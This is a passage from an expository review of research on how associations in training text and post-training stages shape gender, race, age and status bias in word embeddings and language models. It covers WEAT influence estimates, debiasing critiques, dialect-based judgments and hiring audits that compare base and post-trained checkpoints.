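where B is the WEAT effect size, w is the embedding trained on the whole corpus, and w̃ is the one trained without that document. A positive value means that the document increased the bias. Retraining once for every document was out of the question, since one of their corpora had 1.4 million.

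Brunet and colleagues approximated the result instead. GloVe learns from a table of word-pair counts, and the table for a corpus is the sum of the tables for its documents, so removing a document means subtracting its counts. An influence function, a formula for how a model's fitted numbers shift when its data change slightly, then estimates the new vectors without retraining. They simplified the calculation by holding the context vectors and constants fixed. They could then update each word's vector separately, based on how strongly the document had influenced it and how tightly the rest of the corpus constrained it. Only the words in the WEAT lists needed updating, and only if the document changed their counts.

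The two corpora were 29,344 articles from Simple English Wikipedia and 20 years of *New York Times* articles. One Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) measured how science and arts words were associated with male and female words, and the other measured how musical instruments and weapons were associated with pleasant and unpleasant words.

To check the predictions, Brunet and colleagues removed documents and retrained the embeddings. The effect of removing one document is too small to distinguish from the differences between random seeds, so they removed groups of 10 to 10,000. They chose 40 groups for their large predicted effects and 36 at random, and trained five embeddings without each group, for a total of 380. Across the chosen groups, the predictions accounted for at least 98.5 percent of the variation in the actual changes for each combination of corpus and test. Removal changed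 the bias significantly for 38 of the 40 chosen groups but only two of the 36 random groups, about as many as would be expected by chance. The method's main error was to underestimate the change when the bias reversed direction.

For the science and arts test on Simple English Wikipedia, removing the documents that contributed most had these effects:

| Documents removed | Share of the corpus | Change in bias | Change when simpler word counts chose the documents |
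|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03% | −40% | −4% |
| 30 | 0.10% | −57% | −23% |
| 100 | 0.34% | −147% | −50% |
| 300 | 1.02% | −187% | −67% |

A fall of more than 100 percent means that the association reversed, and science words became the set more closely associated with women. Removing the ten documents that had most reduced the bias raised it by 32 percent. Removing 1,000 *New York Times* articles, or 0.07 percent of the total, reversed the association.

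The effects of most of the influential articles made sense. Those that increased the bias included obituaries of male astronomers and a list of new members of a scientific academy, almost all men. One that reduced it was "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky". Some of the most influential articles contained none of the science or arts words in the test, only synonyms for them, so counting gendered words next to a fixed list of terms would miss these articles.

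The reversal does not show that 1,000 articles account for everything the newspaper conveys about women in science. WEAT gives every word in a list equal weight, so a few articles can change the score by moving the vectors of its rarest words, a weakness that Brunet and colleagues found themselves. Many of the influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their lists. Rare words move more easily because GloVe fits the logarithm of how often two words occur together. If 240 sentences pair a word with "her", removing three of them lowers that logarithm by only ln(240/237), or about 0.01. If only six sentences do, removing three lowers it by ln 2, or about 0.69.

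The effect also appeared in word2vec. Training it without the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the bias in GloVe, less than 1 percent of the corpus, reduced the effect size from 1.35 to 0.11. The embedding still solved ordinary analogies about as well as before. Retraining such small models on altered text takes little compute, and the results are strong evidence that particular documents caused the measured association.

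### What debiasing leaves behind

Developers may prefer to correct a finished embedding rather than edit its training text. Bolukbasi and colleagues combined ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", to find a single direction g that represents gender. They then removed that direction from every word that should be neutral:

w′ = [w − (w · g) g] / |w − (w · g) g|

They also adjusted the gendered pairs so that a neutral word such as "nurse" is equally close to both words in each pair, which leaves no gender bias by this measure.

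In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed that much of the pattern survives the correction. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words in the original embedding, excluding words that are gendered by definition, and had an algorithm sort the corrected vectors into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original gender 92.5 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent before the correction. A classifier trained on 1,000 corrected vectors predicted the original gender of 4,000 other words with 89 percent accuracy. Accuracy was 97 percent for another method, which trains GloVe to confine gender to one number in each vector that users can then discard.

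The correction changes each neutral word's position relative to "he" and "she" but largely preserves its position relative to other neutral words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg warn that a program for screening résumés could still learn to favour men from such clusters, even if it never uses an explicitly gendered word.

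Bolukbasi and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They called such links indirect bias and estimated that gender accounted for 67 percent of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball". They also pointed out that many words with the same gender association are similar for good reasons, as "mathematician" and "geometry" are. Gonen and Goldberg's percentages therefore overstate how much prejudice remains. Their most female words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and their most male ones "rookie" and "journeyman", and these two groups would probably form separate clusters because of their subjects alone. The warning about résumé screening still holds, because a program can use a legitimate similarity as a substitute for gender.

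A correction can thus succeed on the measure it targets and still let bias affect the same decision in other ways. Karvonen and Marks also removed a direction, but from the activations of large language models. They checked the result on hiring decisions, which is a more informative test.

### Rare names and unpleasant words

In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) tested whether WEAT scores reflect local attitudes. They collected 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. For each area, they took a word2vec model trained on tweets from all the areas and trained it further on 500,000 local tweets. They then measured whether White names were closer than Black names to pleasant words. They repeated the process five times and averaged the results.

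The scores correlated with five measures related to racial animus, and the correlations remained significant after the researchers adjusted for poverty, education, population and region. When they adjusted only for how often Black names appeared relative to White ones, none of the correlations remained significant.

| Measure | Correlation with WEAT score | After adjusting for name frequency |
|---|---|---|
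| Implicit bias | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Explicit bias | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19 | −0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 |

Places with more racial resentment had lower anti-Black scores, which was already a reason to doubt the measure. Van Loon and colleagues attribute this pattern to word frequency. People use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings tend to place words of similar frequency near each other, so rare names end up closer to unpleasant words. Black names are rarer where fewer Black people live, so the score rises there whether or not people write about Black people with hostility.

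This explanation accounts well for the link with implicit bias, which shrank by about three quarters. It is less convincing for segregation, where the link was no longer statistically significant but kept more than half its size. Adjusting for name frequency may also remove a real effect, because name frequency is closely correlated with the Black share of the population, and attitudes may depend on that share too.

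The criticism affects the use of names more than the whole method. Researchers can choose equally common names, adjust for frequency as van Loon and colleagues recommend, or check the result with PMI. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) reports that, in Wikipedia, word2vec made the most frequent words look male on average, while a PMI measure showed no strong average bias at any frequency. Some of the male bias in word2vec could still be real, since frequent words may have indirect links with men that PMI does not capture.

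Even without a frequency problem, names may not capture all of a corpus's associations with a group. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (Wang, Xue and Greenwald, 2019) compared the sentiment of sentences in English Wikipedia. Sentences that mentioned the groups directly were more favourable to African Americans, while sentences containing names typical of each group were more favourable to European Americans. A model trained on Wikipedia could therefore learn opposite associations for a racial label and for a name.

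### Embeddings alongside large language models

An embedding can still describe a large body of text with far less compute than training a language model takes. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* uses WEAT to compare 82 language editions of Wikipedia and web text in 75 languages, and *Sexist textbooks* applies word2vec and simple counts to 1,255 schoolbooks from 34 countries. Researchers could do the same with a sample of Dolma 3 to test whether it links older workers with decline. They would need to use several algorithms and random seeds, and names that appear equally often.

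Embeddings also show that text alone can produce a stereotype. Word2vec and GloVe have no supervised fine-tuning, human ratings or prompts, so none of these can explain the associations in their vectors. A large language model can learn from the same patterns, but it does not give each word one fixed vector. It can represent "Will" differently as a name and as a verb, depending on the sentence, whereas an embedding combines every use. Even a strong association between older people's names and unpleasant words would not show that a model uses it when choosing between two applicants.

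## Testing whether a learned association changes a decision

An association between a group and a trait in text can bias a decision only if the model learns it, applies it to a member of that group, and changes a score or choice as a result. For example, if writers describe older workers as bad with new software, the model would have to learn that stereotype, treat a 58-year-old applicant as lacking the skill, and give the applicant a lower score because of it.

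| Step | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Text links the group with the trait | Word counts or embeddings from the model's own training text contain the link | The link is absent or runs the other way |
| The model assumes the trait in an individual | Changing only the name changes the age, skill or income the model guesses | The guess stays the same, or the model answers that it can't tell |
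| The assumption changes the decision | Stating the trait in both applications shrinks the gap | The gap stays the same when both applications state the trait |

A simplified equation shows how the steps combine:

effect on the score = a × w × b

Here a is the difference the model predicts between average members of two groups. The weight w, from 0 to 1, is how much the model relies on that prediction instead of on evidence in the application, and b is how many points one unit of the trait adds to the score. Suppose a model predicts that older applicants will do 10 points worse on a software test, and software skill makes up a fifth of the overall score. If the application contains nothing about software, w is 1 and older applicants lose 10 × 1 × 0.2 = 2 points. If it includes a test result and w falls to 0.1, they lose 0.2 points, even though the association is equally strong. Real models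 may not follow this equation, but it shows why the strength of an association alone is not enough to predict the size of a decision bias.

### Age and gender in ChatGPT's résumés

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) examines the association between women and youth in online media and in a hiring tool. The association can be checked against American census data, which show no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce.

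The researchers began with 657,035 images that Google returned for social categories such as "doctor". Human coders put each face in one of seven age bands. In searches that did not specify a gender, they placed women an average of 0.37 of a band younger than men. Coders can misjudge ages, so the researchers also used photographs of celebrities with known birth dates. Women were younger than men by 6.5 years on the film site IMDb, 5.35 years in Google images and 3.27 years on Wikipedia. In a set of YouTube videos of celebrities, 33 percent of women and 20 percent of men were labeled young.

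The comparison with the census is less detailed. The researchers had no figures for age by gender within single occupations, so they compared five broad industries instead. In sales, services and production, women were older than men in every census year examined, but men were older in Google's images.

For text, Guilbeault and colleagues used GPT-2 Large, which OpenAI trained mainly on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They built one scale from female to male and another from young to old, using 50 sentences for each end, and placed 3,495 social categories on both. Categories nearer the male end tended to be nearer the old end, with a correlation of 0.87. Eight other models, including GPT-4, showed similar patterns. But the correlation is across different categories, so it does not measure how writers describe the ages of women and men in the same job. Senior positions may seem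 both older and more male because of their status.

An experiment with 459 Americans tested whether images change people's beliefs. Some participants searched Google for pictures of occupations, while a comparison group searched for unrelated things such as apples. Compared with that group, participants who uploaded a picture of a woman estimated the average age of people in the occupation to be 1.75 years lower, and those who uploaded a picture of a man estimated it to be 0.64 years higher.

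The researchers then had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write résumés for 54 occupations. They used 16 female and 16 male names, matched for popularity, familiarity, ethnicity and perceived age, and requested 20 résumés for each combination of name and occupation, or 34,560 résumés. On average, applicants with female names were 1.6 years younger than those with male names, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 fewer years of relevant experience. Since the prompts for each occupation differed only in the name, this is good evidence that the model assigns traits to individuals based on the gender their name suggests. When ChatGPT chose the applicant's gender itself, the age gap was 1.3 years.

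Finally, ChatGPT scored each résumé from 1 to 100. After adjustment for occupation and name, the score rose by about 0.04 points per year of age. At that rate, the 1.6-year gap would lower women's scores by 1.6 × 0.04 = 0.06 points. Men's scores also rose 0.04 points per year faster than women's, which adds up to about 1.6 points between the ages of 25 and 65. Older men scored highest, while young women scored higher than young men.

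It is unclear whether age itself raised the scores. ChatGPT wrote the résumés it scored, and its older applicants would usually have more experience, which is a legitimate reason for a higher score. In Bone and colleagues' audit of matched profiles, by contrast, the models tended to reject older applicants. Both results could be true if models reward experience but penalise age, and changing only the birth date on ChatGPT's résumés would test this.

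The link from online text to ChatGPT is an inference, because Guilbeault and colleagues had no access to ChatGPT's training data and measured associations inside other models. ChatGPT could have learned the same assumption from post-training examples. The researchers leave the question of how the bias spreads to future research.

### Decisions about speakers of African American English

A speaker's dialect can suggest their race even when the text doesn't mention it. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) used 2,019 tweets in African American English and a translation of each into Standardized American English. In one pair, the tweet begins "I be so happy" and the translation begins "I am so happy". They also used 2,000 tweets in each dialect that were not matched in meaning, because speakers of different dialects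 often write about different things.

The researchers tested 12 versions of five model families, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Each prompt quoted a tweet and had the model complete a statement about what its writer tends to be like. They compared the probabilities of various adjectives for the two dialects. For GPT-2, Google's T5 and Meta's RoBERTa, the adjectives most strongly linked with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". Americans in studies from 1933 and 1951 had chosen the same three to describe African Americans. But when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were prompted about African Americans directly, their most strongly associated adjectives were all positive.

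Dialect also affected decisions. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's statement was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7 percent of speakers of African American English and 62.1 percent of speakers of Standardized American English. When defendants were guilty of first-degree murder, the models chose the death penalty for 27.7 percent of the first group and 22.8 percent of the second.

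Hofmann and colleagues tested whether models respond badly to any nonstandard English by repeating the comparison with other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and with text containing random noise. A general bias against nonstandard English could not adequately explain the stereotypes, which grew stronger as a text contained more features of African American English.

These experiments show that dialect changes both the traits a model assigns and the decisions it makes, but not that the traits cause the decisions. A model could have learned to link the dialect directly with convictions, perhaps from crime reports, without first assigning the speaker traits such as laziness or aggression. Adding the same description of the defendant's character to both versions would help separate these explanations.

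The evidence that the stereotypes came from pretraining text is stronger here than in the ChatGPT study. GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 had no training on human feedback, so human raters could not have taught them the prejudice. Human feedback did not remove it from later models. GPT-3 had no such training, while GPT-3.5 did. The favourability of direct descriptions of African Americans rose from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, on a scale from −2 to 2, but the favourability of stereotypes based on dialect did not change significantly (−1.15 and −1.03). Hofmann and colleagues argue that the models learned these stereotypes from web text, which includes mocking imitations of the dialect, but they did not measure the associations in the training corpora.

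Tonneau and colleagues' 2026 study of advice suggests that newer models still respond to dialect, though it did not repeat the tests of hiring or criminal decisions.

### Models that pass explicit bias tests

GPT-4 correctly answered that it lacked information on 98 percent of the ambiguous questions in a standard bias benchmark. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, tested whether it and seven other models would still show stereotypes in less direct tasks. Like the Word Embedding Association Test, their association test adapts the Implicit Association Test from psychology. The model gets two group labels and a shuffled list of words, and writes one label beside each word. The score is

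bias = N(A, X) / [N(A, X) + N(A, Y)] + N(B, Y) / [N(B, X) + N(B, Y)] − 1

where N(A, X) is the number of words from set X that the model pairs with label A. In one answer, GPT-4 paired "girl" with five humanities subjects and two sciences, and "boy" with five sciences and two humanities subjects. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. Zero means no association, and 1 means that the model followed the stereotype for every word.

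In the decision test, a model wrote short profiles of two people and then assigned them roles. For example, it had to choose which member of a married couple, Julia or Ben, would lead a workshop on weddings and which would lead one on management. On average, the eight models showed bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes in each of the association and decision tests. They made biased decisions about Asian and Hispanic names without showing a biased association. For Buddhism and body weight, they showed a biased association but no significant decision bias.

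To link the two more directly, Bai and colleagues gave GPT-4 both tasks in one prompt. An increase of 1 in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory choice by about 2.68. If those odds were even at a score of 0, the probability would rise from 50 to 73 percent at a score of 1. But combining the tasks may have created part of this link, because a model that has just paired Julia with weddings has that answer in its context when it assigns the workshops and may repeat the pattern.

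The decisions were also less biased when GPT-4 considered one person at a time and answered yes or no. It approved of female students studying science 91 percent of the time and humanities 100 percent of the time. Rozado's hiring audit showed a similar contrast between direct comparisons and separate ratings.

*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the method in medicine with ten newer models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and several from DeepSeek and Qwen. It used 24 sets of groups and traits, such as Black and white patients described as compliant or non-compliant. All ten models showed biased associations, and stronger associations predicted more stereotyped choices. The models' ability to reason in writing did not significantly reduce the bias.

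This replication supports the pattern but provides less evidence about medical treatment. In one decision task, the model wrote profiles of a white and a Black patient, then judged who was more likely to be "adherent" and who "resistant". This tests the same association again in different words. A stronger test would have the model choose a treatment for each patient from a prompt that doesn't mention compliance.

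### Opioid prescribing and the choice of corpus

None of these studies changed the text that a model learned from. Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025) did in *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*. They trained nine small models, one for each combination of three architectures (model designs) and three corpora. The corpus HC4 consists mainly of medical and scientific literature, while SlimPajama and FineWeb contain general web text. They trained each model on 89 billion tokens.

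The researchers gave the models descriptions of patients in pain, ending with words such as "He was prescribed". They compared the probability of each drug name with and without the patient's ethnicity, age or gender. Their score for a group is

net bias = M(over) − M(under)

where M(over) is the number of drugs that became significantly more probable and M(under) the number that became significantly less probable. With nine opioids, it runs from −9 to +9. These are the scores for patients described as American Indian or Alaska Native:

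| Architecture | HC4 | SlimPajama | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −3 | −1 | −9 |
| Llama 3 | +9 | +6 | +8 |
| Mistral | +6 | −5 | −3 |

The corpus changed the direction of the bias in Mistral, but GPT-2 had a negative score with every corpus and Llama 3 a positive one, so the architecture mattered too. The corpus had a more consistent effect for elderly patients. All three models trained on HC4 had negative opioid scores, from −2 to −4, while those trained on SlimPajama scored between 0 and +5. Doctors often advise caution with opioids for older people, so the models may have learned this guidance, rather than a prejudice against older patients, from the medical corpus.

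Maslenkova and colleagues compared corpora within each architecture, so their study is better evidence that training text affects output than an audit of finished models would be. It does not show which association is responsible, because they did not measure how each corpus describes the groups. The corpora also differ in many ways besides how they treat ethnicity. The outputs are the probabilities that the models assigned to drug names. These models had no post-training and at most 179 million parameters, far fewer than models now in use.

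### Weak correlations between associations and decisions

If stronger associations generally caused more biased decisions, measures of the two should rise and fall together. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) compared bias in word embeddings with bias in programs that used them, measured by whether the programs missed more true cases for one group or made less reliable positive predictions about it. Across several tasks and languages, they found positive correlations only in very restricted settings. Many comparisons showed no correlation or a negative one.

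The mismatch may partly come from measuring different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison with association tests built from the words in the application tests. The correlation was then moderate to high for working out whom a pronoun refers to, but remained weak or absent for detecting hate speech. Even where the correlation was high, a WEAT score of zero did not mean the pronoun task was free of bias.

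*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) also found that the correlation depends on the data. An earlier experiment had measured a model's internal bias and its application bias on the same dataset and found a strong correlation. When internal bias was measured on a different dataset, it explained only 2.5 percent of the variation in application bias. The correlation also depends on which measure is used. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021), one version of WEAT correlated strongly with bias in classifying people's occupations, while a popular stereotype benchmark correlated less strongly.

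Further training can also weaken the connection between a model's learned associations and its decisions. Steed and colleagues reported in 2022 that a model's bias before fine-tuning explained little of its bias afterwards. In such cases, the fine-tuning examples may matter more than the associations the model started with.

These studies used older models, but a test of newer ones gave a similar result. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) used Chilean surnames, some of which are associated with the country's elite. To measure the association, X gave eight models a person's surname and had them divide 100 probability points among universities of different prestige, and among types of secondary school. The models also scored 192 invented profiles for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Only the surname changed between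 versions of a profile.

| Model | Extra high-status points for elite surnames over common ones | Effect on decision scores, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | +0.002 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.8 | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | −0.049 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | +0.031 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −0.021 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | +0.095 |
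| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | −0.034 |

Elite surnames are often unusual, so X also compared them with rare surnames that have no known elite status. All eight models still associated the elite names with higher status. For five models, the decision results ruled out an effect larger than 0.1 standard deviations in either direction. The results for the two GPT models were too imprecise to do so. Llama 4 Maverick showed a small advantage for elite names, close to the 0.1 limit, despite having one of the weakest associations.

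The correlation between association and decision bias across the eight models was 0.20. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, so the correlation alone does not rule out a strong relationship. The results for Gemini and Claude are more informative, because both models had very strong associations but near-zero effects on decisions. X did not carry out the planned repeat runs or the English-language version, and the results may not apply to other prompts.

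### When an association leaves a decision unchanged

A model may have learned an association without applying it to individuals. Four of the eight models in Abdullah X's study never guessed a person's status from a surname when the prompt allowed them to answer that the name was not enough. One of the four, GPT-5.4 Mini, had given elite surnames 40.8 extra points when it had to guess. A test that requires a guess can therefore measure an assumption that the model would not otherwise make. For such a model, a is large in the equation but w may be close to zero.

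Relevant evidence can have the same effect. The surname profiles included four kinds of evidence, and the main prompts specified how much weight each should have. In Hofmann and colleagues' trials, the only evidence was a single statement, so stereotypes could influence the decision much more. But the detailed instructions are probably not the whole explanation. When X removed the weights, the difference between elite and common surnames was still not significant in any model after correction for multiple tests.

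The inferred trait may also be irrelevant to the task, which makes b zero. A model can infer that an applicant is wealthy without scoring their programming skills any higher. Two associations can cancel each other out, for example if a name suggests both more experience and less familiarity with new software. A small change in a score may not alter the decision if the applicant is well above or below the cut-off.

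Differences in w and b could also explain why associations predict decisions poorly across models. Suppose the learned skill gap between two groups is 10 points in one model and 4 points in another. If w is 0.1 in the first model and 1 in the second, and b is 0.2 in both, the resulting biases are 0.2 and 0.8 points. The association causes the bias in both models, but the model with the weaker association is four times as biased.

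A decision can also change for reasons other than the association under study. Qwen 3.7 Max scored profiles with any surname lower than profiles without one, by 2.7 points for elite names, 3.3 for common ones and 5.8 for rare ones. A learned association between surnames and social status cannot easily explain why an elite surname would be worse than none. An auditor who had compared only rare and elite names might have mistaken part of this general response to names for class bias.

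## Comparing a model before and after post-training

Tests on a finished model cannot show which training stage produced a bias, but when developers also release the base model, researchers can run the same audit on both. If the base model already shows the bias, the post-training data cannot have caused it. A bias that appears only after post-training seems to come from that stage, but the base model may have had the same bias and answered too erratically for the audit to detect it.

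### The difference-in-differences calculation

It isn't enough to compare older applicants' callback rates before and after post-training, because the rate for younger applicants may change too. Difference-in-differences subtracts one change from the other:

shift = (older − younger, after) − (older − younger, before)

The table applies this to estimates that Bone and colleagues pooled from ten model families. It assumes, for illustration, that the base models pick a younger white man half the time. The other figures follow from the estimates.

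| | Younger | Older | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 50.0% | 47.9% | −2.1 |
| After post-training | 50.8% | 45.1% | −5.7 |
| Change in points | +0.8 | −2.8 | −3.6 |

The older man's callback rate fell by only 2.8 points, but the younger man's rose by 0.8, so the gap widened by 3.6.

Economists who use this method to study a new law have to assume that both groups would have changed equally without the law. That assumption is easy to defend here because a saved base model does not change by itself. The calculation is therefore good evidence of how post-training as a whole affected the measured gap. It does not show whether the gap measured in the base model reflects everything that model had learned about age.

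### Age bias in ten model families

Bone and colleagues tested a base and a post-trained model from each of ten developers, all with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They created ten prompts for each of 76 occupations in which most jobs require a bachelor's degree, sampling job titles, degrees and skills from data on real vacancies and careers. Each prompt had eight versions of the same applicant, one for each combination of two races, two genders and two age groups. They ran each version 20 times, for a total of 76 × 10 × 8 × 20 = 121,600 calls per model.

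Their regression has the form

p = β × Older + λ × (Older × Post) + other terms

where p is the callback rate, and Older and Post are each 1 or 0. The other terms cover race, gender, occupation, model family and how well each applicant's titles, degree and skills fit the vacancy. β is the age gap in the base models, −2.1 points, and λ is the shift, −3.6 points.

The gap moved against older applicants in eight of the ten families. IBM's Granite 4 changed most, from no gap to 10 points. In Falcon H1 and Qwen 3.5, post-training narrowed the gap by 1.2 and 1.7 points. The standard error of the pooled shift is only 0.2 points, but it reflects variation between prompts, not between models. Treating the ten families as the sample instead gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 6 points. The direction of the shift is therefore fairly certain, but its size in an untested model is hard to predict.

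The result also held when the models rated one applicant at a time from 1 to 10. Post-training lowered older applicants' ratings by 0.075 points relative to younger ones.

Race and gender showed no such consistency. On average, post-training moved callbacks 1.5 points towards Black applicants and 1.1 points towards women, but the average racial shift was close to zero without the Gemma 3 and Granite 4 families. Their base versions had disfavoured Black applicants by 7.1 and 6.5 points, and post-training almost eliminated the gap in one and slightly reversed it in the other. Without Nemotron Nano 3, whose preference for women grew from 3.3 to 9.8 points, the average gender shift fell to 0.5 points but remained statistically significant.

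The answer format may explain part of the racial gap in the base models. Each model had to answer with an applicant's full name, and a base model may give a common name a higher probability regardless of the applicant's merits. The format should affect the age results less, because the answer doesn't include the graduation year.

Post-training also made the models more likely to reject the same applicants. Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models picked that applicant in fewer than half of the runs. The share of applicants excluded rose from 5.6 percent with base models to 17.3 percent with post-trained ones, mainly because the models agreed more about applicants' qualifications. Because of age bias, the post-trained models excluded 20.1 percent of older applicants, compared with 14.5 percent of younger ones.

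### Checkpoints of the Olmo models

The Allen Institute for AI also releases the checkpoints between the first and last versions, so Bone and colleagues repeated the audit after each stage of post-training instead of treating it as a single step. Positive figures in the table mean that the model favours the group. The skill weight measures how strongly the callback rate depends on whether an applicant's skills fit the vacancy better than the rival's.

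| Checkpoint | Older | Black | Female | Skill weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −5.1 | +2.0 | +2.6 | 1.30 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | −10.1 | −0.4 | +2.6 | 1.94 |
| After preference optimisation | −9.4 | −0.2 | +2.3 | 2.27 |
| After reinforcement learning | −9.3 | −0.1 | +2.4 | 2.37 |

The age gap doubled during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then barely changed. Of the model's preferences for Black and female applicants, one disappeared during SFT and the other stayed the same. Both should have grown if SFT had only made the model act more consistently on its existing preferences. The later stages increased the skill weight by about a fifth without widening the age gap. Something in the SFT examples may therefore have strengthened the model's response to age in particular.

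This is a single model, and Bone and colleagues caution against inferring too much from it. Nor did they identify which examples were responsible.

### Gender in stories about workers

Gadhia and colleagues followed a different bias through the same stages in the smaller, 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They had each checkpoint write stories about people in 15 occupations without stating their gender, and had another language model judge which gender each story implied. They generated 2,400 stories per checkpoint and excluded those with no clear gender.

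The odds of a female character are the number of stories about women divided by the number about men. An odds ratio compares these odds with the base model's, after adjusting for occupation, education and sampling temperature. The last column shows what each ratio would mean for an occupation whose stories the base model split evenly between women and men.

| Checkpoint | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | Female share, starting from 50% |
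|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 | 70% |
| After preference optimisation | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 | 73% |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 | 76% |

The estimate rises at every stage, but the intervals overlap heavily. The base model clearly differs from the later checkpoints, while the increases after SFT are less certain. Occupational stereotypes persist throughout. Across the four checkpoints, the odds of a female character are about eight times as high for secretaries as for artists, and less than a hundredth as high for carpenters as for artists.

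When the prompt did state the worker's gender, post-training made the content of stories about men considerably more varied. Stories about women were only slightly more varied than the base model's after SFT, and not significantly more varied after the later stages.

Gadhia and colleagues then looked for the cause in the roughly 2.1 million examples used for SFT. These contain 2.41 million female words, such as "she" and "mother", and 2.24 million male ones, so about 52 percent of the gendered words are female. Most mentions of the 15 occupations lean male. Moving towards these proportions would not more than double a model's odds of writing about a woman, so the researchers conclude that neither count explains the change.

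The counts rule out the simplest version of copying, but not every explanation based on the fine-tuning data. A corpus-wide total counts a "she" in a grammar exercise the same as one in a story about an invented engineer. If a small set of fiction examples mostly features women, the model could learn to make its characters female even without a large female surplus in the data overall. The occupation count also used the users' requests, whereas SFT normally trains a model to produce the responses. A better test would count male and female characters in responses to story requests, then retrain the model without those examples.

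The base model continued an opening while the three later checkpoints followed an instruction, as in Thaler and colleagues' study. Part of the jump between the base model and the next checkpoint may therefore come from the different prompt wording. Running the base model's prompt on all four checkpoints would help measure that part. Comparisons among the later checkpoints don't have this problem because those checkpoints shared a prompt.

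### Created or made visible

Even with the same prompt for every version, the comparison is unfair if the base model cannot do the task. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested 43 models on 25 multiple-choice questions from an American census survey. Many answers depended on the order and labels of the options, and the models were particularly prone to choosing "A". Averaged over different orders, the base models' answers were close to uniformly random, even on questions that most people answer the same way.

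In a hiring test, such a model would pick each applicant about half the time and seem free of age bias. Bone and colleagues used software that allowed only the two applicants' names as answers, so even the worst base model gave invalid answers in 0.4 percent of calls. But a valid answer may not be based on a comparison of the applicants.

In the study, qualifications explained on average 9.3 percent of the variation in a model's callback rates before post-training and 16.5 percent afterwards. The base models responded less to the qualifications in applicants' profiles, so they may also have responded less to graduation years.

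A simple model of choice shows how this could hide a bias. Let s be an applicant's advantage over the rival on the model's internal scale, and k how consistently the model acts on it. The probability of a callback is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × s))

Suppose two applicants are equally good, but an old graduation year lowers s by 0.2. With k = 0.5, the older applicant's callback rate is 47.5 percent instead of 50, a gap of 2.5 points. With k = 1.5, it is 42.6 percent, a gap of 7.4 points. The gap has nearly tripled, although the age penalty in s is still 0.2. Difference-in-differences would correctly attribute the extra 4.9 points to post-training, but it would be wrong to conclude that post-training strengthened the model's preference for younger applicants.

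If this happened in the hiring audit, the age gap should have grown most in the families whose base models gave skills the least weight. The table orders the families by the base model's skill weight, with age gaps rounded to whole points.

| Family | Skill weight before → after | Age gap before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.23 → 2.96 | −3 → −1 |
| GLM 4 | 2.22 → 3.01 | −6 → −13 |
| Falcon H1 | 1.92 → 3.13 | −4 → −2 |
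| Ernie 4.5 | 1.71 → 1.97 | 0 → −2 |
| Olmo 3 | 1.30 → 2.37 | −5 → −9 |
| Ministral 3 | 0.59 → 2.55 | −2 → −6 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.30 → 3.29 | −1 → −2 |
| Nemotron Nano 3 | 0.20 → 1.79 | 0 → −5 |
| Moonlight | 0.06 → 0.81 | 0 → −5 |
| Granite 4 | 0.03 → 2.83 | 0 → −10 |

The pattern broadly fits. In the first four families, whose base models already relied substantially on skills, the age gap widened by only 1 to 2 points on average and narrowed in two cases. In the last five, it widened every time, by about 5 points on average. The base version of Granite 4 responded to neither skills nor age, so its lack of an age gap isn't evidence that it had learned nothing about older workers.

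But noise cannot fully explain the change in GLM 4, whose skill weight rose by about a third while its age gap doubled. This suggests that post-training made age count for more. In Gemma 3, by contrast, the skill weight increased enormously and the age gap hardly at all. Post-training probably strengthened the preference in some model families and mainly revealed an existing one in others.

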